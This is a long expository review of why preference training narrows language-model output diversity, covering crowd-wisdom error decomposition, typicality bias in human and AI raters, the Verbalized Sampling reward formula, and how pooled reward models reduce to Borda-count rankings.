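Each copy of the model guesses more accurately than the average person, although the person who guessed 110 was closer than any of them. Raters who knew the truth and scored each guess by its squared error would prefer the model. Yet answers that are better individually can be worse as a collection, and here the people's average is off by 10 while the model's is off by 20. The model is therefore the better choice for someone who can ask only once and doesn't know which person is the good guesser, but someone who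 can average three guesses would do better to ask the people.

By this identity, more spread helps the crowd only if average individual error rises by less than the spread does. If the people had guessed 50, 110 and 170, the variance would be 2,400, four times as large, but the average squared error would have risen to 2,500 and the crowd's squared error would still be 100. The tail of weak answers in the analogy experiment may have been this unhelpful kind of spread.

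The same trade-off appears when people combine forecasts from several AI models. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament, such as whether Discord would announce plans to go public before July 2025. The best combination of five forecasts, with at most three allowed from any one model, had two from a model the researchers had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

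Grok 4 was third best on its own, but removing it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, more than removing any other member. On this scale, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their predictions were so similar that either could largely replace the other. These differences are small, and the gains would probably shrink on new questions because the researchers chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it.

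All of this requires a true value. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) also proves the identity for weighted averages, but notes that it holds only for squared error. Aitchison and colleagues rely on later work that extends it to other scores, including the logarithmic one they used. No extension covers a request to name a tree, because no tree is the true answer and an oak and a maple can't be averaged.

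On requests like that one, models do not simply keep the most common human answer and drop the rest. *The One-Word Census* had complete human data for 14 categories and gave each model one vote for its most frequent answer. The models' top answer matched the people's in five categories, and in the other nine it was one that people gave less often. Removing mistakes from the human answers would not produce that result.

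### When people agree more without knowing more

A group's answers may become more alike because people have corrected their mistakes or because they have copied one another. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tried to tell these apart by asking 144 students in Zurich for figures they were unlikely to know exactly, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's guesses, or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money only for getting close to the truth, so they had no financial reason to agree.

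When students saw other people's guesses, the spread of their own guesses fell sharply, but the error of the group as a whole did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of guesses. The whole group was more likely to finish on one side of the truth, yet the students became more confident.

Farrell, a critic of the experiment, pointed out that individual students did get closer to the truth. *Reply to Farrell* (Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues, 2011) uses the identity to explain how this could happen without the group improving. If the crowd's error stays the same and the variance falls, the average individual error falls by the same amount. A rater who scored the students' answers one at a time would have preferred the final round to the first, although the group knew little more than before. The experiment shows the same pattern as the invented example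 of the three guesses, except that the collection stayed about as good instead of getting worse.

Social influence can also make group estimates more accurate. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* describes an online experiment in which estimates improved when influence was spread across the network and got worse when it was concentrated. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that concentrated influence did better when the first guesses had a long tail of very high values, while evenly shared influence did better when the guesses were closer to a bell curve. A few enormous guesses can dominate the average of a long-tailed set, so giving extra weight to one person, who probably didn't make one of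 them, often brings the result closer to the truth.

Dropping extreme guesses can also make a crowd more or less accurate, depending on the guesses. In the Zurich experiment, the students' first guesses of Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 people per square kilometre. The true figure was 184 and the median guess was 130, so ignoring the highest guesses would have removed most of the error. For the ox, Wallis notes that removing equal numbers of guesses from both ends moves the average away from 1,197 lb and toward the less accurate median, because the extreme guesses were individually bad but balanced each other. Judging guesses one at a time doesn't reveal whether removing the extremes would help.

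### When the majority is wrong

The case for common answers also depends on people making different mistakes, but sometimes most people make the same one. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because it is a large, famous city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg, and the people who said no probably knew that. Weighting the votes by confidence did not help, because the two sides were about equally sure.

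Prelec and colleagues proposed a different way to combine the answers. They asked each person for an answer and a prediction of how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer. People who said "yes" expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while people who said "no" knew about the common mistake and expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than the share of people who actually said it, so the method chose "no".

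The researchers use two possible worlds to explain why this should work. In the real one, where Harrisburg is the capital, 60% of people say yes. In an imaginary one, where Philadelphia is the capital, 90% would say yes. People know both percentages but not which world they live in.

Suppose everyone starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely and treats their own impression as evidence. A person inclined to say yes gives the imaginary world a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, and predicts that 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78% of people will say yes. A person inclined to say no gives it a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, and predicts 66%. With 60% of people in the first group and 40% in the second, the average prediction is about 73%, but only 60% say yes. "No" is the surprisingly popular answer because it gets 40% of the vote when people expected about 27% on average.

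The method can also agree with the majority. Most people correctly said that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and this was the surprisingly popular answer.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors most on state capitals, by 48%, and by 14% on general knowledge. It can only recover what some respondents know, and it can fail if the evidence available to all of them is misleading.

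The artworks show most clearly how the most common answer can be worse than one picked at random. Art professionals judged whether each work was worth more or less than $30,000. Expensive works are rare, so each professional leaned toward a low price when unsure, and a majority vote strengthened this shared bias. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work in the higher range, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. For these works, a model that always gave the professionals' most common answer would be right less often than a model that gave each answer as often as they did.

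Ratings may not reveal this kind of error. If most people believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most raters drawn from the same population will presumably mark "Philadelphia" as correct and "Harrisburg" as wrong, unless they look it up. A high rating is good evidence that a common answer is right only if the raters can recognise a right answer. The analogy experiment suggests that people can often do this even when they could not have produced the answer themselves, but it is much less certain that they can when they have learned a fact wrongly.

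### Merging several answers into one

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the view that language models lose little of value when their answers become less varied. It argues that post-training removes variety in two mostly harmless ways, by discarding irrelevant or unhelpful text that the base model would have produced and by combining points that the base model spread over several replies into one longer reply.

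They compared the base version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with Llama 2 Chat, the assistant that Meta made from it. Both were the smallest versions, with 7 billion parameters. The models answered 434 questions on disputed topics, each of which allows a plain yes or no, and 50 open-ended questions, mostly from online forums, such as who was the greatest woman in history. The researchers drew five replies per question and measured how alike the replies were by their vocabulary. For each pair, they divided the number of word stems that both replies contained by the number that appeared in either:

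$$\text{similarity}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Post-training roughly doubled this similarity on the disputed questions, from 0.17 to 0.36, and tripled it on the open-ended ones, from 0.11 to 0.34. Average helpfulness, which GPT-4 scored from 1 to 5, rose over the same step from 2.21 to 4.78 on the disputed questions and from 3.08 to 4.94 on the open-ended ones. The replies to disputed questions also became about eleven times as long. Length alone doesn't explain the similarity, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to those questions were much shorter than Llama 2 Chat's and even more alike.

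To find out what was missing from the chat model's replies, Lake and colleagues compared each one with five from the base model. They measured the overlap in words and had GPT-4 judge, again from 1 to 5, how fully the chat reply covered the information in each base reply. GPT-4 also tended to score base replies as unhelpful when they contained a lot that the chat reply lacked. One such reply was a block of computer data that did not answer the question. The chat model usually covered the content of the helpful base replies.

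On the disputed questions, GPT-4 also sorted the replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's replies took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both. The chat model's five replies to a question were also more likely to fall under the same label. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the chat model had less distributional pluralism than the base model but more Overton pluralism. A user who asked once would learn more about the disagreement from the chat model, even though it would give 100 users similar replies.

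This partly addresses the worry about collections, because each user sees the alternatives. But it works only where a reply has room for several answers. A model can list the arguments for and against a policy, but it cannot merge ten short stories into one and keep what made each different. Presenting both sides is also not always an improvement. One of the disputed questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and a balanced reply may be less accurate than a plain no.

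A second experiment supports the idea that post-training selects from what the base model could already produce. The researchers gave the base model example questions with the chat model's replies and short summaries of the replies. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five base replies had a similarity of 0.33 to the chat model's reply, nearly the same as the 0.34 between the chat model's own replies. However, the summaries included one of the reply that the base model was supposed to match, so the result shows that the base model can write such replies when given strong hints, but not how often it would write them without hints.

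The evidence for harmless narrowing also has weaknesses. The models are small and date from 2023, and the researchers warn that larger ones may behave differently. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge both whether content was missing and whether it was worth having. They checked a small number of its judgements and generally agreed with them, but GPT-4 was itself post-trained and may undervalue replies that don't sound like an assistant's.

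The comparison also favored the chat model because the base model saw only the question under a plain heading, a format in which such models often wander off the subject. With three example exchanges and some instructions, the base model's helpfulness on the open-ended questions rose from 3.08 to 4.34, while the similarity between its replies reached only 0.24. Prompting alone therefore produced about two thirds of the gain in helpfulness with a little over half of the increase in similarity. On the disputed questions, it produced about 70% of the gain with about a third of the increase. The chat model was still more helpful on both sets of questions, so the remaining loss of variety may also have improved helpfulness, but these averages cannot show how much of that loss was necessary. Later experiments test the claim more directly by separating the lost variety into errors and correct answers.

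## The view that raters reward familiarity

Raters might score typical answers highly partly because they are familiar. The case for typical answers assumes that raters do so because the answers are good. If familiarity also raises scores, a common answer would get a higher score than a rare one of the same quality, and a model trained on the scores would lose good answers as well as bad ones. Psychologists found that people prefer typical faces, and later other typical things, long before language models existed.

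### Average faces

In the 1870s, Francis Galton photographed several portraits onto one plate, giving each a fraction of the total exposure time. Features that the sitters shared came out clearly, and individual ones faded. He hoped the method would reveal the typical face of a criminal. But the composites looked less villainous than the individual men, and Galton remarked that they were better looking than their components.

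Langlois and Roggman (1990), in *Attractive Faces Are Only Average*, repeated the exercise with a computer. They digitised photographs of faces, averaged them in groups of up to 32, and asked adults to rate the individual faces and the composites. In all six samples, three of men and three of women, raters found the composite more attractive than almost every face in it, and composites became more attractive as more faces were added.

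Critics proposed other explanations for why blended faces are attractive, such as that blending photographs smooths the skin and makes a face more symmetrical. Langlois, Roggman and Musselman (1994), in *What Is Average and What Is Not Average About Attractive Faces?*, replied that none of these alternatives could account for the results. *Averageness, Exaggeration, and Facial Attractiveness* (1996) found a similar result using a caricature program, which can move a face's features toward the average or away from it. Faces became more attractive as they moved closer to the average, and caricatures were not attractive.

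The average face is still not the most attractive one. Perrett, May and Yoshikawa (1994) made a composite of a large set of women's faces and another of only the most attractive faces in the set. Raters preferred the second, and liked it even more when the researchers exaggerated its differences from the first. This is compatible with the result that caricatures are usually less attractive than the original faces, because a caricature exaggerates whatever is unusual about a face rather than what attractive faces have in common. If writing works the same way, readers could prefer a conventional story to most human stories and still prefer the best human stories to the conventional one.

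What counts as average also depends on the comparison group. *Locating attractiveness in the face space* found that average features made a face more attractive only when they were average for the face's own group. Text raises the same problem, because what is typical of the internet as a whole may not be typical of what a particular rater reads.

### Exposure and ease

Halberstadt and Rhodes found that people prefer typical dogs, birds, fish, cars and watches, just as they prefer average faces. The explanation that average faces signal health, so that people who liked them chose better mates, therefore cannot fully explain the preference. Vogel et al. (2020) list further examples among consumer goods and suggest a more general cause, that a typical item is the most familiar member of its category and the one people can classify with the most certainty.

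Familiarity alone can increase liking. In experiments that Robert Zajonc published in 1968, people came to like nonsense words and unfamiliar characters more after seeing them repeatedly, without learning anything about them. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect. One explanation, which de Vries, Holland and colleagues (2010) describe, is that people learn from each harmless encounter that the thing is safe. However, exposure to a particular item can't explain why people like a composite face they have never seen.

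A second idea covers both cases. People process familiar and typical things quickly and easily, and they may take this ease, which psychologists call fluency, as a sign that the thing is pleasant. In *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind*, Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues (2006) tested this on patterns of dots, which have nothing to do with mates or health. They made two families of patterns, "Acks" and "Blubs". For each family, they placed eight dots at random on a grid to make a prototype, then moved the dots by varying distances to make distorted versions.

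Sixty-eight students studied 80 example patterns, rated the attractiveness of 120 new ones, and then sorted the new patterns into two categories, Acks and Blubs, as fast as they could. They tended to find patterns closer to the prototype more attractive (a correlation of 0.37) and easier to sort, and they tended to prefer the patterns they sorted faster (0.48). When the researchers held sorting speed constant, the correlation between typicality and attractiveness fell from 0.37 to 0.20. In a second experiment, where the prototypes were a square and a diamond, it fell from 0.80 to 0.62. Ease of processing therefore explains only part of the preference for typical patterns.

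In a third experiment, the researchers recorded activity in the cheek muscle that people use to smile, to check whether the attractiveness ratings reflected feeling or only a judgement of how good an example each pattern was. Prototypes of a family that participants had just studied produced a quick positive reaction in this muscle, compared with prototypes of an unfamiliar family.

The explanation for dot patterns could easily apply to sentences too. A sentence made of expected words in an expected order is easy to read, and lay readers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and Dhillon praised passages for this ease. But ease can also make a text better, while a typical dot pattern has no benefit for the viewer. A reader who prefers the clearer of two explanations is not making a mistake.

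### The liking for new things

People also like novelty, which makes ratings harder to predict. Hekkert, Snelders and van Wieringen (2003) asked people to rate consumer products for typicality, novelty and beauty. Neither typicality nor novelty alone correlated clearly with beauty, because typical products are seldom new and the two effects cancelled out. When the researchers held one constant, the other had a strong positive effect. People liked the newest design that was still recognisable as a good example of its kind. The industrial designer Raymond Loewy had called this principle "most advanced, yet acceptable".

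*The joint effect of typicality and novelty on aesthetic pleasure* proposes that typicality meets a need for safety, that novelty meets a need for exploration, and that people most like products that meet both needs. If so, the balance between the two should shift with the situation. For example, surprise should matter more in a joke than in advice about which pills are safe to combine. But even a rater who values novelty may reward an answer that the model gives everyone, because a joke can seem fresh to someone reading it for the first time.

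### A formula for typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, turned this psychology into a formula for the reward that a model learns from raters:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

The first term is the true quality of answer $y$ to question $x$. The second is typicality, which Zhang and colleagues measure as the answer's log-probability under a base model. A base model assigns high probability to conventional wording. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much typicality adds to the reward. The last term is noise that depends only on the question, so it does not affect which answer to that question gets the higher reward.

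The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a prediction about choices. If two answers are equally good, the odds that a rater prefers the first are the ratio of their probabilities raised to the power $\alpha$:

$$\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, raters choose each answer half the time. With $\alpha = 1$, if one answer is twice as probable as the other, they choose it two thirds of the time. A negative $\alpha$ would mean that raters prefer less probable answers.

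To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers needed pairs of answers with the same true quality. They used HelpSteer, a public dataset from Nvidia in which people scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs in which both answers to a question had the same correctness score, and tested whether the more typical answer tended to have the higher helpfulness score. They measured typicality by the average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

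The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama as the base model and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. The difference in typicality between the two answers in a pair had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on this scale, calculated from the reported odds. Raising that difference from one standard deviation below zero to one above increased an answer's chance of winning by 17 percentage points with Llama and 19 with GLM. The effect is clear, but an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival won only about 59% of the time.

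A second estimate used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness instead of excluding them. It gave slightly lower values, 0.46 and 0.49. The reported odds also imply that differences in typicality were about twice as large across all pairs as in the matched pairs, so answers that differ in correctness seem to differ more in probability too. This could be because wrong answers often contain improbable text, but the published figures do not show whether the wrong answers were the less probable ones.

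### The check on other datasets

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four more datasets. Most of these lack separate scores for correctness, so they could only count how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one. They took 2,500 pairs from each dataset and used five smaller base models. The share ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The effect was generally somewhat stronger with larger base models.

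This adds less support than four datasets might suggest. GPT-4 labeled one of them, UltraFeedback, so that dataset cannot show what people prefer. The Skywork collection mixes labels from people and models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports that Skywork also includes the data from HelpSteer2, another of the four. The remaining dataset, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, has only human labels and showed the weakest effect, from 51.6% to 56.4%. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two points, so the lowest figure is not clearly different from chance.

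A share above 50% could mean that raters favour probable text because it is familiar, or that base models assign higher probability to better text. An earlier version of *Verbalized Sampling*, submitted to another conference, presented the same percentages as the rate at which base models agree with human preferences. The numbers fit both explanations equally well, and only the test on matched pairs is meant to distinguish between them.

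### How a small bias can narrow a model

If raters do have this bias, its effect on training follows from the formula for the best possible model under RLHF:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Put the biased reward in place of $r$. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the right-hand side becomes

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\; e^{\epsilon(x)/\beta}$$

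The last factor is the same for every answer and disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The one before it simplifies, because the exponential of a multiple of a logarithm is a power. It equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha/\beta}$. Combining it with the first factor gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

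The bias raises the starting distribution to a power $\gamma$ greater than 1. Suppose a base model gives three equally good answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\gamma = 2$, these become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the new probabilities.

| Answer | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
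| Third | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.49 | 1.23 | 0.45 |

The three answers would keep their starting shares without the bias, but the bias increases the share of the most common answer even though it is no better than the others. Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as a tiebreaker, which should matter most for requests such as jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good. In this argument, the output narrows even if the reward model predicts raters' choices exactly and the optimisation is perfect.

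The strength of the effect depends on $\beta$ as much as on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.57, $\gamma$ is 2 when $\beta$ is 0.57, about 5 when $\beta$ is 0.14, and 6.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting in DPO. At that setting, the first answer makes up 97% of the output.

A rare answer can still persist if it is good enough. For the third answer to become as common as the first, its true reward would have to be higher by $(\alpha + \beta)\log(0.5/0.2)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no bias, that difference is 0.09, which means unbiased raters would prefer the third answer 52% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and the same $\beta$, it is 0.61, and unbiased raters would have to prefer the third answer 65% of the time. The bias therefore removes answers that are as good as the common ones and some that are moderately better.

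### Applying the estimate to whole answers

These examples take $\alpha$ from one scale and apply it to another. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over all its tokens. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the average is the sum divided by $n$. Putting that average into the reward changes the exponent to

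$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta n}$$

With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is still 6.7 for a one-token answer, but it is 1.03 for a 200-token answer. So for answers of ordinary length, the estimate does not justify the exponent that the examples above apply to the base distribution.

The bias would still affect long answers. An answer one standard deviation more typical than another has a reward about 0.35 higher, and with $\beta = 0.1$ training would multiply its relative probability by $e^{3.5}$, or about 33. Any feature that raters like to the same extent, such as a friendly tone, would have an equally large effect. The correction removes the special result that the bias sharpens the whole starting distribution by a large power. The correction doesn't apply to one-word answers such as "oak", but nobody has estimated $\alpha$ on them. The analogy experiment gives no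 reason to expect a large value, since the models' lead there was larger when their answers were rarer words.

The derivation also uses one model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, in two roles. In the reward formula, it is the base model, whose probabilities represent typicality. In the KL penalty, it is normally the model after imitation training. If the two differ, the solution is the imitation-trained model's distribution multiplied by a power of the base model's. This still favours typical text, but it no longer just sharpens the imitation-trained model's own distribution.

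### Whether typicality stands in for quality

The estimate of $\alpha$ measures bias only if answers with equal correctness scores are also equal in quality. Two answers can both be correct while one is clear and relevant and the other rambles. The clear one would probably be both more helpful and more likely under a base model, and the regression would count the difference in helpfulness as bias. A regression could also hold constant HelpSteer's scores for coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Zhang and colleagues adjusted only for correctness. Even answers with the same correctness score may differ slightly in correctness, because the rating scale doesn't capture small differences.

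Other research shows that probability and quality are closely connected. *When are likely answers right?* found that answers to which a model assigns higher probability are often more likely to be correct, depending on the task, model and generation method. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried and failed to create pairs of short stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They used Zephyr, a small open model, and either made its sampling more random or picked ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. They then read eight pairs without knowing which story was which.

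Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. In one of the low-scoring stories, a map shows a river, in the next line the river has not existed for centuries, and a paragraph later someone must have erased it. The two readers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. In a regression, this could look like a taste for typicality, although the readers had good reasons for at least some of those choices. Eight pairs is a very small sample, and the readers were the researchers. The stories also came from a small model, and a stronger one might write unusual stories that are coherent.

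Format and length could also account for part of $\alpha$. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection and found that when only one answer had a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that people consistently but modestly prefer longer answers. Length matters here because the first few tokens of a text are hard to predict, and they make up more of the average in a short text. When Nik Khah and Bahreini scored stories without the preceding prompt, the one-word story "Silence" scored as extremely surprising. Including the question, as Zhang and colleagues' formula does, should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

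Some evidence also goes against a steady preference for probable text. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) compared human quality ratings across the full range of model probability. Ratings generally rose with probability, but the most probable sentences were surprisingly bad, which the paper calls the likelihood trap. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) found that highly rated text, whether written by people or models, tended to carry about as much information as natural language usually does. They suggest that text with much less information is dull or repetitive, and text with much more is hard to follow. This resembles the product design finding that people want something between the predictable and the strange.

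A constant $\alpha$ cannot describe a preference that reverses. It may be a fair approximation for the answers in HelpSteer, which all come from language models and lack the extremes. But the experiments on poems, advice and stories compared models with people, who write less predictably. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measured this gap in fiction. A preference for typical text estimated from fairly predictable answers need not extend to human writing. If it did, the trained writers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues should have favoured the AI passages, but they strongly preferred the human ones. A taste for typical text may therefore be strong in some raters and absent or reversed in others.

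No one seems to have directly replicated the estimate, although later papers often cite it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) repeats the finding in its review of earlier work, then reports that models can also be more varied than the data they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. That result concerns training on examples, not on preferences, so it does not contradict Zhang and colleagues. A better test would measure the predictability of human and model answers that independent experts consider equally good, then check whether ordinary raters still choose the more predictable ones.

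### Whether AI judges share the taste

If AI judges favour predictable text, ratings could reward it even if people do not prefer it. Researchers usually measure predictability by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each token in a text. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka and Takahashi (2024) found that GPT-4 significantly favoured its own answers. They also found that AI judges gave low-perplexity text higher scores than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. They conclude that the judges' apparent preference for their own writing is really a preference for familiar writing.

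In a larger experiment, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between human and AI descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) rebuilt the results from 21,828 choices and also found that AI judges' preference for AI text was not specific to their own model's text. The AI judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. Judges favoured their own model's text by an extra 1.9 percentage points on average, too little to distinguish from zero.

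People and AI judges therefore had opposite preferences in this case, which is hard to explain by a shared taste. However, the experiment did not measure predictability, and the AI judges may have been responding to some other feature of the descriptions. Their choices also often depended on the order of the options. In the runs that recorded this effect, order alone typically decided about 40% of the items.

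Predictability explains only part of what AI judges prefer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gave a judge pairs of answers in different languages and compared its choices with the answers' difference in perplexity. The correlation was between −0.3 and −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation. The judge still favoured English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same.

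Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training creates this preference. They followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through imitation training and DPO. The model at each stage wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to "A" or "B" as the better story, because a base model cannot reliably give a written verdict. They showed each pair in both orders and adjusted for length.

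Training made the writing more predictable. The stories' surprisal per token, measured with a base model from the other family, fell by 7 to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% for Zephyr, and almost all of the drop occurred during imitation training. The models' preferences as judges changed little. The base version of OLMo-2 already slightly favored the more predictable story, by about 2.5 percentage points on an average pair, and no trained judge favored it by as much as one point more than its base model did. The estimate is rough because there were only ten prompts, but an increase of much more than five points is unlikely given the data, even for the pairs that differed most.

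The researchers found other problems when they asked which story was more creative instead of which was better. Both base models passed a basic check, preferring a story to the same words in random order, but every trained judge failed it. One version of Zephyr picked the scrambled text 87% of the time. It may have treated "creative" as "unusual", which is the opposite of a bias toward typicality.

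These 7-billion-parameter models are far smaller than the judges that leading developers use. The result also does not contradict Wataoka and Takahashi, who compared finished judges with people and did not follow one model through training. A judge might come to prefer predictable text during pretraining, when it learns to predict text. Similarly, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models trained on the same preference data favoured different values depending on their base model. A reward model could therefore prefer conventional answers even if the people who supplied its training data did not.

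AI judges can also exaggerate preferences that people hold weakly or not at all. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to be longer, more flattering, vaguer, more technical or more list-like, with about the same content, and then compared the choices of people, reward models and AI judges. AI judges chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, and people about half the time. Across the five features, the correlation between having a feature and being chosen averaged 0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. An AI judge's preference for a conventional answer is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer it too.

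## The view that combining and optimising ratings causes the narrowing

A model could become narrow even if no individual rater had typicality bias, a preference for familiar answers. Combining many people's choices into one score can rank a compromise first even though it is nobody's favourite, and optimising that score can make the model almost always give the kind of answer that only a slim majority prefers.

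### How a compromise wins

Suppose raters judge condolence letters that range in formality from 0 to 10. Half the raters think the ideal is 0, and the other half 10. A letter's utility to a rater, meaning how much the rater values it, is −0.02 times its squared distance from that rater's ideal. Each rater chooses between two letters according to the Bradley-Terry model, with their own utilities as the rewards.

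If everyone now chooses between a letter at 5 and a letter at 0, the first group's utilities are −0.5 and 0, so they choose 5 about 38% of the time. The second group's are −0.5 and −2, so they choose 5 about 82% of the time. Overall, the middle letter wins 60% of the comparisons. It beats the letter at 10 by the same margin, and the letters at 0 and 10 tie. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of these three comparisons gives the middle letter a reward about 0.40 higher than the others. If the starting model wrote 45% of its letters at 0, 10% at 5 and 45% at 10, the optimal model under RLHF with β = 0.1 would write the middle letter 85% of the time.

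This example reproduces the pattern in the rating studies. If people wrote the letters they liked best, half would be at 0 and half at 10, and the average utility across all raters would be −1. A model that always wrote at 5 would average −0.5. Raters who scored one letter at a time would therefore favour the model, even though familiarity plays no part and every rater prefers some of the human letters. In one sense the higher score is fair, since the middle letter is the best single choice for a reader whose taste is unknown. The loss appears only in comparison with a model that learns each user's taste, which could give everyone a utility of 0.

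The result depends on how quickly a letter loses value as it moves away from a rater's ideal. The table compares three possibilities, each scaled so that a letter 10 steps away has a utility of −2.

| Utility falls with | First group chooses 5 over 0 | Second group chooses 5 over 0 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 38% | 82% | 60% |
| Distance | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| Square root of distance | 20% | 64% | 42% |

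For two equal groups, the middle letter wins exactly when one group gains more from it than the other loses. This happens when ratings fall with the squared distance from the rater's ideal, because small departures then lower them only slightly. If ratings fall with the square root of the distance, even a small departure lowers them a lot, as when someone who wants a vegetarian meal gains little from one with half the meat. With the square root, the reward model would rank 0 and 10 equally, above 5, and training would keep both.

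The middle letter's advantage also depends on raters being inconsistent in their choices. If all the utilities in the squared case were ten times as large, the first group would almost never choose 5 and the second almost always would, so the middle letter's share would fall to 50.3%. Pooling therefore favours compromises only for some kinds of question and some kinds of rater.

### What a reward model learns from people who differ

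Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out in general what a standard reward model learns when raters differ in ways the data do not record. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed.

They proved that the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival placed below it on a ballot. For answers, the equivalent is the average chance of winning a comparison:

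$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters' choices that favour $a$ over $b$. The reason is short. At the best fit, the rewards $r$ satisfy, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a, b)$$

The left side is the number of wins that the fitted rewards predict for $a$, and the right side is the number $a$ actually had. Predicted wins increase with reward, so an answer with more wins must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

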